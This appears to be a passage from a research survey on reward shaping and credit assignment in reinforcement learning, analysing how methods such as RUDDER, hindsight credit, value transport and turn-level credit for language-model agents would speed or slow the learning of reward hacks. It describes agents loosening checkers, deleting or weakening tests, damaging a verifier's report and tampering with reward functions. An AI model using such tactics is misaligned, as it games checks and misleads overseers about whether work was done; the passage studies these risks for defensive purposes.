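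Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates $Q(s,a)$ include the potential of the state. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about where the reward lies, which experience corrects if it is wrong.

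### Choosing a potential

The guess can be crude. In a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, Ng and colleagues used the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, with a minus sign, because each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. A second grid had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before it went to the goal. The potential there was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

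where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, which gives the agent a reward for every subgoal. The same formula would guide an agent through a long exploit if the designer knew its steps. A designer who doesn't know them would reward progress on the honest task, and that helps the exploit only where the two paths overlap.

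Klassen notes that learning would be easy if $\Phi$ were set to the optimal value of each state, and that approximating this value might give a good potential. But the optimal value is based on observed reward, so in a flawed environment a closer approximation leads the agent more directly to the exploit, as the potentials of 2 and 1 did.

### What shaping does for learners that use whole episodes

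Because $G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, the potential acts as an additional baseline in a Monte Carlo policy gradient, so it can reduce noise but cannot change the average gradient. In GRPO with $\gamma = 1$, it does not change the advantages, because every rollout in a group starts from the same state and loses the same $\Phi(s_0)$.

Potential-based shaping therefore does not cut the search for the six-step exploit from a million episodes to 60 for such a learner. If the agent completes three steps and then fails, it receives three bonuses, but a penalty at the end cancels them, so the return is the same as if it had completed none. To benefit from the bonuses before the agent first finishes the exploit, a learner has to bootstrap or have a critic that predicts the later reward.

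In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) similarly argue that, for algorithms in general, shaping preserves the ranking of policies but need not speed up learning, because the algorithm still explores to solve the long-term credit problem. Even if the potential equalled the optimal value, so that a myopic agent could act perfectly, an algorithm with a long horizon would still look ahead unnecessarily.

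Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect of shaping by running PPO and deep Q-learning on 77 shaped versions of their 33 small gridworlds. Shaping typically made a difference of a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for deep Q-learning, based on the median error of three bounds that ignore the reward function and so predict no change. A larger effect on deep Q-learning would be expected because it bootstraps, though the two algorithms differ in other ways too. The effective horizon ranked the changes better than chance, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning, but its predictions of their size were typically off by factors of 2.4 and 12, respectively.

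Cheng and colleagues proposed shortening the horizon at the same time. Their method uses a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the long-term value of each state, and a mixing coefficient $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The agent learns with the reward $r + (1-\mu)\gamma h(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, and with the lower discount factor $\mu\gamma$. At $\mu = 0$ the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything later, much as MONA relies on the overseer's approval. Training then raises $\mu$ towards 1, so the agent gradually replaces the guess with its own experience.

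They illustrate the choice of heuristic with a chain of ten states in which the best policy has to accept a reward of −0.2 early on. When they used the values of a myopic policy as the heuristic, the agent failed to find the best policy at $\mu = 0.5$. The random policy earned less from the starting state than the myopic one, but its values worked as a heuristic because they rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the optimal values. The same would hold for an exploit whose setup requires an initial loss of reward. The values of a policy that never accepts that loss do not reflect the exploit's reward, while those of a policy that sometimes reaches the exploit by chance do.

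### Counting the tests a program passes

Language models that write code often get a partial reward at the end of the episode, equal to the fraction or number of tests the code passes. This reward remains in the episode's total return, so it can guide even a learner that uses only whole-episode returns. Unlike potential-based reward shaping, however, it can change which strategy is best.

Yang and colleagues used such a reward for T1, their 122-billion-parameter terminal agent. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent that met some of a hard task's requirements got zero, just like one that met none, and complete successes were too rare to learn from. So they set the reward to $P/20$, where $P$ is the number of checks that passed. The table compares this with other rewards for a small task with 4 tests and a larger one with 20.

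| Reward | 2 of 4 tests | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction passed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fraction passed × 0.4 until solved, then 1 (an earlier T1 version) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Number passed ÷ 20 (T1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues preferred the count because the task designers gave harder tasks more tests and meant each test to represent a similar amount of work. Each test is worth 0.05, and the median task had 4 tests and the largest about 35, so a complete solution earns 0.2 on the median task and about 1.75 on the largest. The last test is worth the same as the first, so the count gives no bonus for finishing.

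T1's reward is finer in amount than a pass-or-fail reward but just as late, since it still arrives on the final token.

#### Longer trajectories

Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent for each additional test it passes can encourage it to prolong its trajectories just to pass more tests. In their experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. They tried several adjustments for length, one of which subtracted a penalty for longer trajectories, but trajectories still grew without limit, to more than 50 turns.

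The 122-billion-parameter run used the plain test count as its reward. Its average trajectory grew from about 10 turns to about 21 and levelled off after 60 training steps. Because the growth stopped and the agent's benchmark scores rose over the same period, Yang and colleagues conclude that the extra turns went into passing more tests rather than padding.

In the evaluations, the trained model averaged 94 turns per task, compared with 32 for the model it started from. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, it took 164 to 473 turns before it ran out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 to 40. The researchers acknowledge that the averages do not show whether the extra turns were productive.

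The number of turns can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. In another of their runs, the step that summarised the agent's history failed 98.3% of the time. The agent lost track of what it had done and repeated finished work, and its average rose from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have lowered its reward without restoring its memory.

#### What the agent could do to the tests

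Partial credit changes which kinds of tampering raise the reward. Suppose a program passes 6 of 10 tests and the agent can alter the test files. Deleting the 4 failing tests raises the fraction of tests passed from 0.6 to 1 but leaves the number passed at 6. Adding 10 trivial tests raises the fraction to 0.8 and the number to 16. If the agent instead loosens the failing tests one at a time, each change raises both the fraction and the number, whereas a pass-or-fail reward stays at zero until the agent has loosened all four. If the agent finds each change with probability 0.1, partial credit cuts the search from 10,000 episodes to 40.

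Exploits that earn little reward can also get large updates. If seven of eight rollouts on a hard task pass no tests and the eighth hardcodes the expected answer to one test, the eighth earns 0.05 under the T1 reward. GRPO would still give it an advantage of +2.65, the same as for any rollout that outscores seven tied ones.

Yang and colleagues trained T1 with PPO and did not rescale the rewards, which avoids this problem. Their main defence was to screen the tasks before training, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reject those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution or checks too weak to confirm that the agent had met the goal. They also kept the divisor at 20 throughout training. If they had divided by the highest count in each batch, one extreme trajectory could have changed the reward of all the others.

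The verifier runs inside the computer environment that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering while it runs. Yang and colleagues list read-only test files and checksums as next steps.

The design could reward an agent for damaging the verifier's report on individual tests as a setup step. If that report is missing or unreadable, the reward falls back to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a typical task with 4 tests, a complete solution earns 0.2 with the report and 1 without it, so an agent that could damage the report without affecting the overall verdict would multiply its reward by five. Yang and colleagues record the cause of every unreadable report, which would help them notice such damage, and they describe no case of it.

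#### Partial credit that never reaches the learner

Partial credit helps only if the trajectory that earned it is used in training. To save time, Yang and colleagues start more rollouts than they need and cancel the slowest. In one step they cancelled 48 of 561. This favours fast trajectories, so a quick exploit would usually finish in time, while partial progress on long, hard tasks is the most likely to be discarded.

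Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same reward and tasks. The model solved 46 of 89 benchmark tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps, while the main PPO run had solved 50 after 10. Partial credit alone evidently did not guarantee progress, though two checkpoints are limited evidence. They have not run a matched comparison between the test count and a pass-or-fail reward. Their benchmark scores measure task success, not how often exploits earned reward during training.

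### From small exploits to reward tampering

Partial progress can also come from a sequence of environments. An agent first learns an easy exploit, then applies the same habits to a task with a harder one. The last environment doesn't have to reward the intermediate steps.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such a sequence. Models trained on gameable environments generalised from sycophancy to more serious forms of gaming. The most serious is reward tampering, in which the agent changes the function that determines its reward so that it earns a high reward however badly it does the task.

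Practice on easy exploits can make the actions that harder ones need more likely, which shortens the search just as a better starting policy does. For a language model, learning one habit may be enough to have this effect, because looking for the checker before starting work is the first step of many exploits.

Denison and colleagues built their environments to be gameable, so their result shows that models can progress from easy exploits to harder ones, but not how often ordinary training gives them the chance. Anthropic's 2025 study and the Countdown-Code experiments also found that hacking spreads beyond the tasks where models learned it. Neither repeated the curriculum, because the models started with descriptions or examples of hacks instead of working up from easy exploits.

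### All-or-nothing rewards

A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for partial exploits, but it also slows honest learning because it gives no credit for partial solutions. An honest solution with six necessary steps is as hard to find by blind search as a six-step exploit. T1's stalled first run may be an example of this slowdown.

How exploits score relative to honest work matters as much as how quickly either is learned. Suppose eight rollouts attempt a hard task. One rewrites the checker and gets full marks, and the other seven honestly pass 20%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the tests. The table shows the GRPO advantage of the exploit and of the best honest attempt under three rewards.

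| Reward | Exploit | Best honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Fraction passed × 0.4 until solved, then 1 | +2.58 | 0.00 |
| Fraction passed | +2.06 | +0.79 |

Under the pass-or-fail reward, training pushes the model away from its best honest attempt as strongly as from its worst. When the reward is the plain fraction, training reinforces the best honest attempt along with the exploit, so honest work has a chance to improve before the exploit takes over. Prime Intellect's experiments showed a similar competition, in which the hidden hack took longer to take hold when the model could steadily improve at the visible task.

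The capped fraction reduces the reward for partial exploits, since passing only some tests dishonestly earns at most 0.4. But the cap shrinks the rewards for honest partial work by the same factor, and a complete exploit gets nearly as large an advantage as it does under pass-or-fail rewards.

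## Methods that assign credit more accurately

Some methods leave the return of each episode unchanged and try to identify which steps produced it, whereas rewards for partial progress change what an agent can earn. More accurate credit speeds up learning when a reward arrives late, whether the reward comes from good work or from an exploit.

### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER to turn credit assignment into a prediction problem. It works in four steps:

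1. The agent plays episodes to the end, and a buffer keeps those with unexpected returns.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads an episode one step at a time and keeps a memory of it, learns to predict the return of the whole episode after every step.
3. Each step receives the change in this prediction as its new reward.
4. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, the difference becomes an extra reward at the end.

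If $\hat G_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and the prediction before the episode counts as zero, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

The predictions in the middle cancel when the agent adds up these rewards, so every episode keeps its original return.

Suppose an agent in the five-step example exploits 90% of the time after a setup and always submits after "work". An accurate network predicts a return of $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$ as soon as the agent sets up, and keeps predicting 1.8 through the three idle steps. If the agent then exploits, the return is 1.9. RUDDER therefore gives "set up" a reward of 1.8, about 95% of the return, and "exploit" a reward of 0.1. The original rewards were −0.1 and 2.

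The split depends on how often the agent already exploits after a setup, which is the probability $p$.

| $p$ | New reward for "set up" | For "exploit" after a setup | For "submit" after a setup | For "work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

As long as the agent rarely exploits, the credit stays with the exploit. It moves to the setup as the exploit becomes routine. As in the first section, "set up" earns more than "work" only when $p$ exceeds 0.1.

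Once the predictions are accurate, the expected sum of the later rewards is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent can judge each action by its average immediate reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, one setup raises the agent's estimate for setup by 0.18. A Monte Carlo learner would raise it by 0.19 if an exploit follows and by 0.09 if an honest submission follows. RUDDER removes this variation.

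A network can predict the return without identifying the step that caused it. In the five-step example, every state after the setup shows that the checker is loose, so a network could predict the return from the last state alone and give the earlier steps no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps. The checker changes only at the setup, so the change appears only in that step's difference.

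The buffer also affects how exploits are learned, because training samples episodes more often when the network predicted their returns badly. If an agent exploits 2% of the time after a setup, an episode with a completed exploit returns 1.9, which is 0.98 more than predicted, while honest episodes have almost no error. The network would therefore train on the new exploit much more often than the exploit occurs.

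#### What the experiments found

One task used to test RUDDER has the same structure as a setup with a short-term loss. An agent on a 31×31 grid can walk to a time bomb and defuse it, or run away. Every step towards the bomb immediately lowers the agent's reward and every step away raises it, but an agent that reaches the bomb has a 50% chance of earning 1,000 at the end. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned to go to the bomb faster than Monte Carlo learning, Q(λ) and a tree-search method at every delay tested. It also learned faster than every method it was compared with on The Choice and on Trace-Back, which was designed to be hard for potential-based shaping.

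The results on Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 of 52 games and raised the final score in 29, with three runs per game. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the agent gets its reward only at the end. In that game, RUDDER assigned the reward to the actions that steered the ball.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. In Atari, they split episodes into 500-frame pieces. A language-model agent's trajectory can be hundreds of times longer than one of these pieces.

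### Hindsight credit assignment

Ordinary value estimates predict the consequences of an action, whereas *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) estimates how likely it is that the agent took an action, given the state it later reached. If this probability is higher than the policy's original probability of choosing the action, the action helped to bring that state about.

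Let $h_k(a \mid s_0, s_k)$ be the probability that the first action was $a$, given that the agent was in state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. They prove that

$$q^\pi(s_0,a) = r(s_0,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s_0, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s_0)}\, r_k\Big]$$

The average includes all episodes, even those in which the agent took a different first action. Each later reward is weighted by the ratio, which is 1 for an action that did not affect the chance of reaching that state.

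In this example, the same agent sets up half the time and exploits after 90% of setups. If it finds a loose checker at step 4, it must have set up, so the ratio is $1/0.5 = 2$ for "set up" and 0 for "work". Half of all episodes reach step 4 with a loose checker, and their average reward at that step is 1.9. The value of "set up" is therefore $-0.1 + 0.5 \times 2 \times 1.9 = 1.8$, which is correct.

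*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method as leaving unchanged the probabilities of actions that do not affect the chance of reaching a rewarding state. Suppose again that at step 2 the agent chooses at random between two ways of formatting a note. Knowing that the checker is loose reveals nothing about which format the agent chose, so both formats have a ratio of 1 and receive no credit. An ordinary policy gradient would still shift the agent's preference between them in every episode.

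Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that looks back from the return instead of a later state. It multiplies the observed return by

$$c(a \mid s, G) = 1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}$$

where $h(a \mid s, G)$ is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given the return $G$. The proof requires that every possible return could follow the action. The five-step example breaks this condition, because an agent that always submits after "work" gets a return of exactly 1 only by working. If the agent sets up 90% of the time, the formula gives "set up" an average credit of $0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.18$ and "work" a credit of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Training would then discourage the setup, although it is worth 0.8 more.

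Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on a task called Delayed Effect, in which the first choice decides the outcome but the states in between look identical. A learner that bootstrapped from those states failed, like the critic that had no information about the loosened checker. Monte Carlo learning succeeded until the researchers added random rewards along the way. The version that conditions on states was the most robust to this noise, while the version that conditions on returns did about as well as Monte Carlo because it had to model the noise. These results are averages over 100 runs on chains of a few steps where only one decision mattered, whereas a setup-then-exploit strategy depends on two.

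The agent also has to learn the probabilities $h$ from its own episodes, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies learning them from limited data as an open problem. Data is especially limited for a newly discovered exploit, since the agent may have completed it only once or twice.

### Temporal Value Transport

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, use an agent's own memory to decide where credit should go. The agent stores a summary of every step. Later, when it predicts how much reward is still to come, it retrieves the stored steps that help with the prediction. If the retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the predicted value to the reward of the remembered step:

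$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

Here $t'$ is the time of the retrieval, $w_{t'}[t]$ is the weight the retrieval put on step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the jump (0.9 in one experiment). The algorithm doesn't apply the jump to steps too recent to need it, and the steps between $t$ and $t'$ don't affect the calculation.

The Key-to-Door task is a setup followed by a payoff. In the first phase, the agent can pick up a key, which earns no reward. In the second, it collects apples for reward. In the third, it can open a door for a final reward if it has the key. When the apple rewards varied a lot, only the agent with value transport reliably learned to pick up the key. A simpler agent without discounting also learned this when the apple rewards varied little, but did worse as the variation grew.

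Hung and colleagues describe how the agent learned:

- At first it picked up the key by chance in a small fraction of episodes.
- Standing at the door, it learned to recall whether it had the key, because this predicted the reward.
- Each recall then sent value back to the moment when it picked up the key, which made the pickup more common.

The agent could also chain two preparations, fetching a key to see a coloured square and then remembering its colour for a later choice. In the five-step example, the same process would strengthen the setup after a few lucky exploits, but it would not help the agent find the exploit.

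Unlike RUDDER, value transport changes an episode's return, because it adds the transported value as a fictitious reward on top of what the agent earns. Harutyunyan and colleagues call the method biased for this reason, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that spurious retrievals can distort behaviour on tasks that need no long-range credit. Suppose an agent that always submits retrieves unusual events, such as the setup, but not ordinary work. In a version of the example long enough for transport to apply, "set up" would gain up to $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and "work" would gain nothing. The agent would start to prefer the setup, even though it actually earns 0.1 less. The checker would then be loose in most episodes, giving the agent many chances to try the exploit.

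### Do these methods help exploits as much as honest work?

RUDDER preserves each episode's return, and therefore each policy's expected return, so the best policy does not change. Hindsight credit assignment, when its conditions hold, estimates the same values with less noise. Neither method uses information about which outcome was intended. Every number in the RUDDER table would be the same if "set up" meant reading the documentation and "exploit" meant finding a better honest solution, with the same rewards.

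This guarantee applies to a learner that still sums all the later rewards. A learner that uses only the immediate new reward depends on the network's accuracy, and a wrong prediction could favour either kind of strategy.

More accurate credit may not help honest solutions and exploits equally in practice, because it helps most where ordinary credit is worst. Noise in the gradient tends to grow with the length of a trajectory, and the exploits that agents attempted in *SWE-Marathon* were much shorter than honest work. Uniform credit may therefore hinder long honest solutions more than short exploits, in which case accurate credit would help the honest solutions more. But when a setup comes many turns before its exploit, accurate credit would help the exploit more, because noisy credit makes such strategies hard to learn.

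Accurate credit can also make an agent abandon a strategy sooner. At $p = 0.02$, the setup earns 0.92 and honest work earns 1. A learner with precise estimates detects this small disadvantage and stops setting up, whereas one with noisy estimates may drift towards the setup by luck and learn the exploit's value.

### Credit for each turn of a language-model agent

Zhang found 56 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main contribution is a way to assign credit when training language models. The methods for agents usually aim to replace GRPO's single score for a whole trajectory with a score for each turn. The table describes six approaches from Zhang's survey and what would determine a setup's credit under each.

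| Approach | How a turn gets credit | What the setup's credit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level critic (AgentPRM) | A critic trained by TD learning predicts the value after each turn | Whether the critic recognises that the checker is loose |
| Critic with extra information (SWEET-RL) | The critic sees the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory during training | Whether it judges the answer or the score |
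| Sampled continuations (VinePPO) | The model restarts from an intermediate point several times, and the rewards are averages over these restarts | How often the continuations exploit |
| Imagined alternatives (C3, HCAPO) | A language model guesses how the episode would have gone with a different turn | Whether the language model foresees the exploit |
| Progress estimate (SPA-RL) | A small network estimates progress, and each turn gets the change | Whether loose checkers have led to high rewards |
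| Comparison from the same state (GiGPO) | Turns taken in the same state compete with each other | How the rollout scores against others that were in that state |

In the group of eight rollouts with one exploit, comparing choices made from the same state rewards the setup but not the exploit. All eight rollouts make their first choice in the same state, so the setup is compared with seven cases of "work". Only one rollout reaches the loose checker, so there is nothing to compare the exploit with and it gets no relative credit. Its credit has to come from the score of the whole trajectory.

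VinePPO samples continuations to estimate what the policy will actually do, which requires restarting the episode from the middle. For an agent that edits files and calls outside services, this means restoring the whole environment. AgentPRM avoids this by learning a critic, and is reportedly eight times more sample-efficient than sampling continuations. C3 and HCAPO avoid it by using a language model to estimate what would have happened. Zhang warns that such estimates don't measure an action's effect unless they are checked against real restarts.

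#### Hindsight from the correct answer

*PBSD* gives a detailed example of hindsight for search agents. The method runs the same language model twice over each finished trajectory, once as usual and once with the correct answer in its prompt. A turn's score is the difference in log-probability:

$$s_t = \log p(a_t \mid \text{history}, \text{answer}) - \log p(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

By Bayes' rule, the sum of these scores over a trajectory equals the log of how much more likely the correct answer has become after seeing the trajectory. A turn with a positive score is one that a model aware of the answer would have been more inclined to write. The method then multiplies the GRPO advantage $A$ of the trajectory by a weight for each turn:

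$$w_t = 1 + \mathrm{sign}(A)\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\tanh(s_t/\delta),\, -c,\, c\big)$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the sensitivity and $c$ limits the change. Scores near zero are mostly noise, so those turns keep a weight of 1. In a successful trajectory, turns that support the answer get more credit, and turns that count against it get less. In a failed trajectory, the supporting turns get a smaller penalty.

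A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method correctly answered 35.8% of 300 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. The same model scored 32.3% when trained with GRPO and 29.8% before reinforcement learning. Three competing methods scored between 28.3% and 32.0%, all below GRPO, so more detailed training signals do not always help.

An exploit would still earn credit under this scheme, though its setup would be reinforced less. Knowing the right answer gives a model no reason to loosen a checker, so the setup would probably score near or below zero. But the weight never changes the sign of the advantage. In the group of eight, where the exploiting rollout has an advantage of +2.65, a limit of $c = 0.5$ would leave the setup with at least +1.3.

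#### Reading the environment's replies

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by matching the environment's text against lists of phrases, without a critic. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up" counts for it, and a run of useless actions brings a further penalty. The result determines a weight that multiplies the turn's return. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO. On the shopping task WebShop, it completed 75.9%, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO and 78.7% for another recent method.

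Weights like these can change which action training favours. Suppose loosening the checker produces a message such as "file saved", and the list counts this as progress. If the agent always submits, the setup has a return of 0.9 and honest work has 1. A weight of 1.2 on the setup raises its return to 1.08, so training would favour it before any exploit had earned a reward.

### When a judge scores each step

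Other methods add a judge's score for each step to the reward. This changes the objective in the same way as a bonus for partial progress, and its effect on an exploit depends on what the judge recognises. A judge that recognises the setup and deducts 0.1 for it raises the threshold for $p$ from 10% to 20%, but the full exploit still earns more than honest work unless the deduction exceeds 0.9. MONA needs much smaller differences in approval to discourage the setup, because it removes the later reward from the update. A judge that mistakes the setup for good preparation increases the reward for it.

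In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of how the task is going before each action, and training converts the assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Completing the task earns 1. At full strength, eleven of the agent's own positive assessments therefore add more reward than completing the task.

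Wang and colleagues recognise that the extra reward is not potential-based and would bias the final policy. They leave it out for the first 40 training steps, raise it to full strength over the next 10, hold it there for 20 and then reduce it to zero by step 80. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% with ordinary GRPO and 96.9% with this method. It scored 91.4% when it wrote the assessments but received no reward for them, so about half of the gain came from the agent commenting on its own progress.

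Fading out the extra reward removes the agent's incentive to flatter itself, but it may not remove a habit the agent has already learned. If the agent learned a setup while the judge's reward favored it, and also learned to exploit that setup, the observed reward alone would sustain the strategy.

How the step scores are combined also matters. Zhang describes an argument from PURE, a method for training models on step-by-step scores, that summing the scores encourages reward hacking because a model can add safe, high-scoring steps. PURE instead values a state by the lowest score still to come. If a judge gives nine steps 0.9 and a recognised setup 0.1, the sum is 8.2, and an agent could make up for the low score by adding more safe steps. The minimum is 0.1, and adding steps can't raise it. Using the minimum protects against the setup only if the judge notices it.

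### Finding the step that made a reward possible

A developer who sees a suspiciously high reward can use the same calculations to look for its source. Hung and colleagues measured which pixels most affected their agent's value prediction in the first phase of Key-to-Door, and the key stood out. RUDDER's redistributed rewards in Bowling similarly show which moments contributed to the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that measuring the effect of small changes to the input can miss actions that contributed a lot, so they prefer to look at changes in the predicted return.

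The RUDDER table shows that this tool can miss the setup when an agent has only begun to exploit. At $p = 0.02$, the prediction jumps at the exploit, and the setup looks slightly worse than ordinary work. The setup stands out only once the agent exploits regularly. To find it earlier, a developer could reset to the state before a step, change the action and measure how the return changes. The table does this for one episode with a return of 1.9.

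| Change | What the agent does afterwards | Return | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set up" becomes "work" | Still exploits | 0 | 1.9 |
| "Set up" becomes "work" | Chooses again, and submits | 1 | 0.9 |
| "Exploit" becomes "submit" | The episode ends | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Both actions are necessary, and the size of each drop depends on what happens next. The drops also do not add up to 0.9, the amount by which the strategy beats honest work. A method called SCAR divides credit between parts of a model's reasoning using the Shapley value, which averages an action's effect over every order in which the actions could be added. Starting from honest work, the setup changes the return by −0.1 if it comes before the exploit and by +1.9 if it comes after, for an average of 0.9. The exploit changes it by −1 or +1, for an average of 0, so the whole gain is credited to the setup.

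Changing one step at a time fails when the agent has prepared the same exploit twice. If it loosened the checker at two turns, undoing either change alone would make no difference, so both would look harmless. The developer would have to undo them together to see their effect.

Zhang proves that replays give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if the replays of the action and of its alternative start from exactly the same state and continue under the same rules. A log of the agent's text is not enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's counterexample, the agent's action always matches a hidden condition and the reward is always 1, so the effect of the action can't be worked out from the log. An agent that edits a checker only when the checker is already broken would produce this kind of log. Restoring the state means restoring the files, the running programs and the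 model's internal state. Identical replays also need to be repeated to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Replays also take a lot of compute. Running ten replays from each turn of a 100-turn episode means generating 1,000 continuations, which takes about as much compute as 500 full episodes. A prediction network could first narrow the search to a few turns.

### The missing comparison

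The papers on these methods report scores on games, benchmarks and small diagnostic tasks, and those scores don't measure how often an agent earned its reward by hacking. Zhang audited how 42 of the papers report their results, checking things such as baselines, computing budgets and uncertainty, but not reward hacking. None of the experiments described so far compares hacking under weak and strong credit assignment. Farquhar and colleagues came closest, but their experiments changed the optimisation horizon and so changed what training rewards.

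A direct test would keep the flawed reward, the full horizon, the starting policy and the number of rollouts the same, and change only how credit is assigned. One group of runs would use GRPO's uniform credit, and another would use turn-level credit from restored states, which preserves returns. A third group would add a judge's score for each turn. The environment would contain an exploit and an honest preparation strategy with the same rewards, number of necessary steps and delay. The starting policy would use both equally often, so that a difference in exploration could not explain the result. Hidden tests would measure the intended outcome.

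If return-preserving credit works the same way whether or not the designer intended a strategy, the agent should learn both strategies earlier by about the same number of episodes, and by more as the delay grows. The judge's score should favour one strategy over the other, depending on whether the judge recognises the setup. Each condition would need many runs, because repeated runs of the same recipe in the SimHack experiments began to hack at different times.

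## Simulator bugs exploited by evolved and trained agents

The training methods described so far change the probability of individual actions, so they need a rule for how much credit each action gets. Evolutionary algorithms do not need one. They run many slightly different policies, score each by its total reward, and build the next policy from the ones that scored best. A setup action and its exploit are parts of the same policy, so both get credit no matter how many steps separate them. Researchers have reported simulator exploits from these algorithms since the 1990s, and most of the well-known cases date from before 2020.

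### Credit for a whole policy

Evolution strategies (ES) are a common version for neural networks. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, used the update

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $j$ counts updates. Each $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algorithm adds $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the parameters, plays an episode with this altered copy and records its return $F_i$. It then moves the parameters towards the alterations that came with high returns.

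The formula follows from the same identity as the policy gradient. ES maximises the average return of the altered copies, and the gradient of that average is the mean of $F\epsilon/\sigma$. ES makes its only random choice when it alters a copy at the start of the episode, whereas a policy gradient relies on a random choice at every step.

Salimans and colleagues argue from this difference that ES suits long episodes. If no single action has much influence on the return $R$, the variances of the two gradient estimates are roughly

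$$\mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}[\epsilon/\sigma]$$

The policy gradient's noise grows almost in proportion to episode length, as in the bound given earlier, but the expression for ES does not contain the length. Discounting or a critic can reduce the policy gradient's noise but may introduce bias when actions have lasting effects.

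They tested the claim on the Atari game Pong by letting the agent act on every frame, or on every second, third or fourth. Acting on every frame gives about four times as many decisions per episode as acting on every fourth, but the agent learned about equally fast in all four settings, in around 100 updates. They still cut off unusually long episodes to keep their processors busy, so a setup would get no credit for a payoff that came after the cut-off.

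The noise in ES depends on the number of parameters instead. The squared length of $\epsilon/\sigma$ averages $d/\sigma^2$ for a network with $d$ parameters, so irrelevant parameters add noise just as irrelevant actions do in a policy gradient. In theory, the number of updates needed for a general problem grows linearly with $d$. Salimans and colleagues argue that the problem's difficulty matters more than the network's size. For example, a network that receives every input twice has twice as many parameters, but its task is no harder. On most Atari games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the final scores of A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic.

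The five-step example shows what ES still needs. Suppose a policy has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It sets up if $a$ is above zero, exploits a loose checker if $b$ is above zero, and always submits after "work". Both parameters start at −1, so the unaltered policy works honestly.

| $\sigma$ | Copies that set up | Copies that set up and exploit | Average gradient for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | −0.008 |
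| 1 | 15.9% | 2.5% | +0.014 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 9.5% | +0.037 |

The gradient for $a$ is positive only if more than 10% of the copies would exploit a loose checker, the same threshold as for the policy gradient. Here that requires $\sigma$ above about 0.78. Every number in the table would be the same with 400 idle steps instead of three, so the delay doesn't make credit assignment harder for ES, but some copies still have to perform the whole strategy.

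### The Q*bert bug

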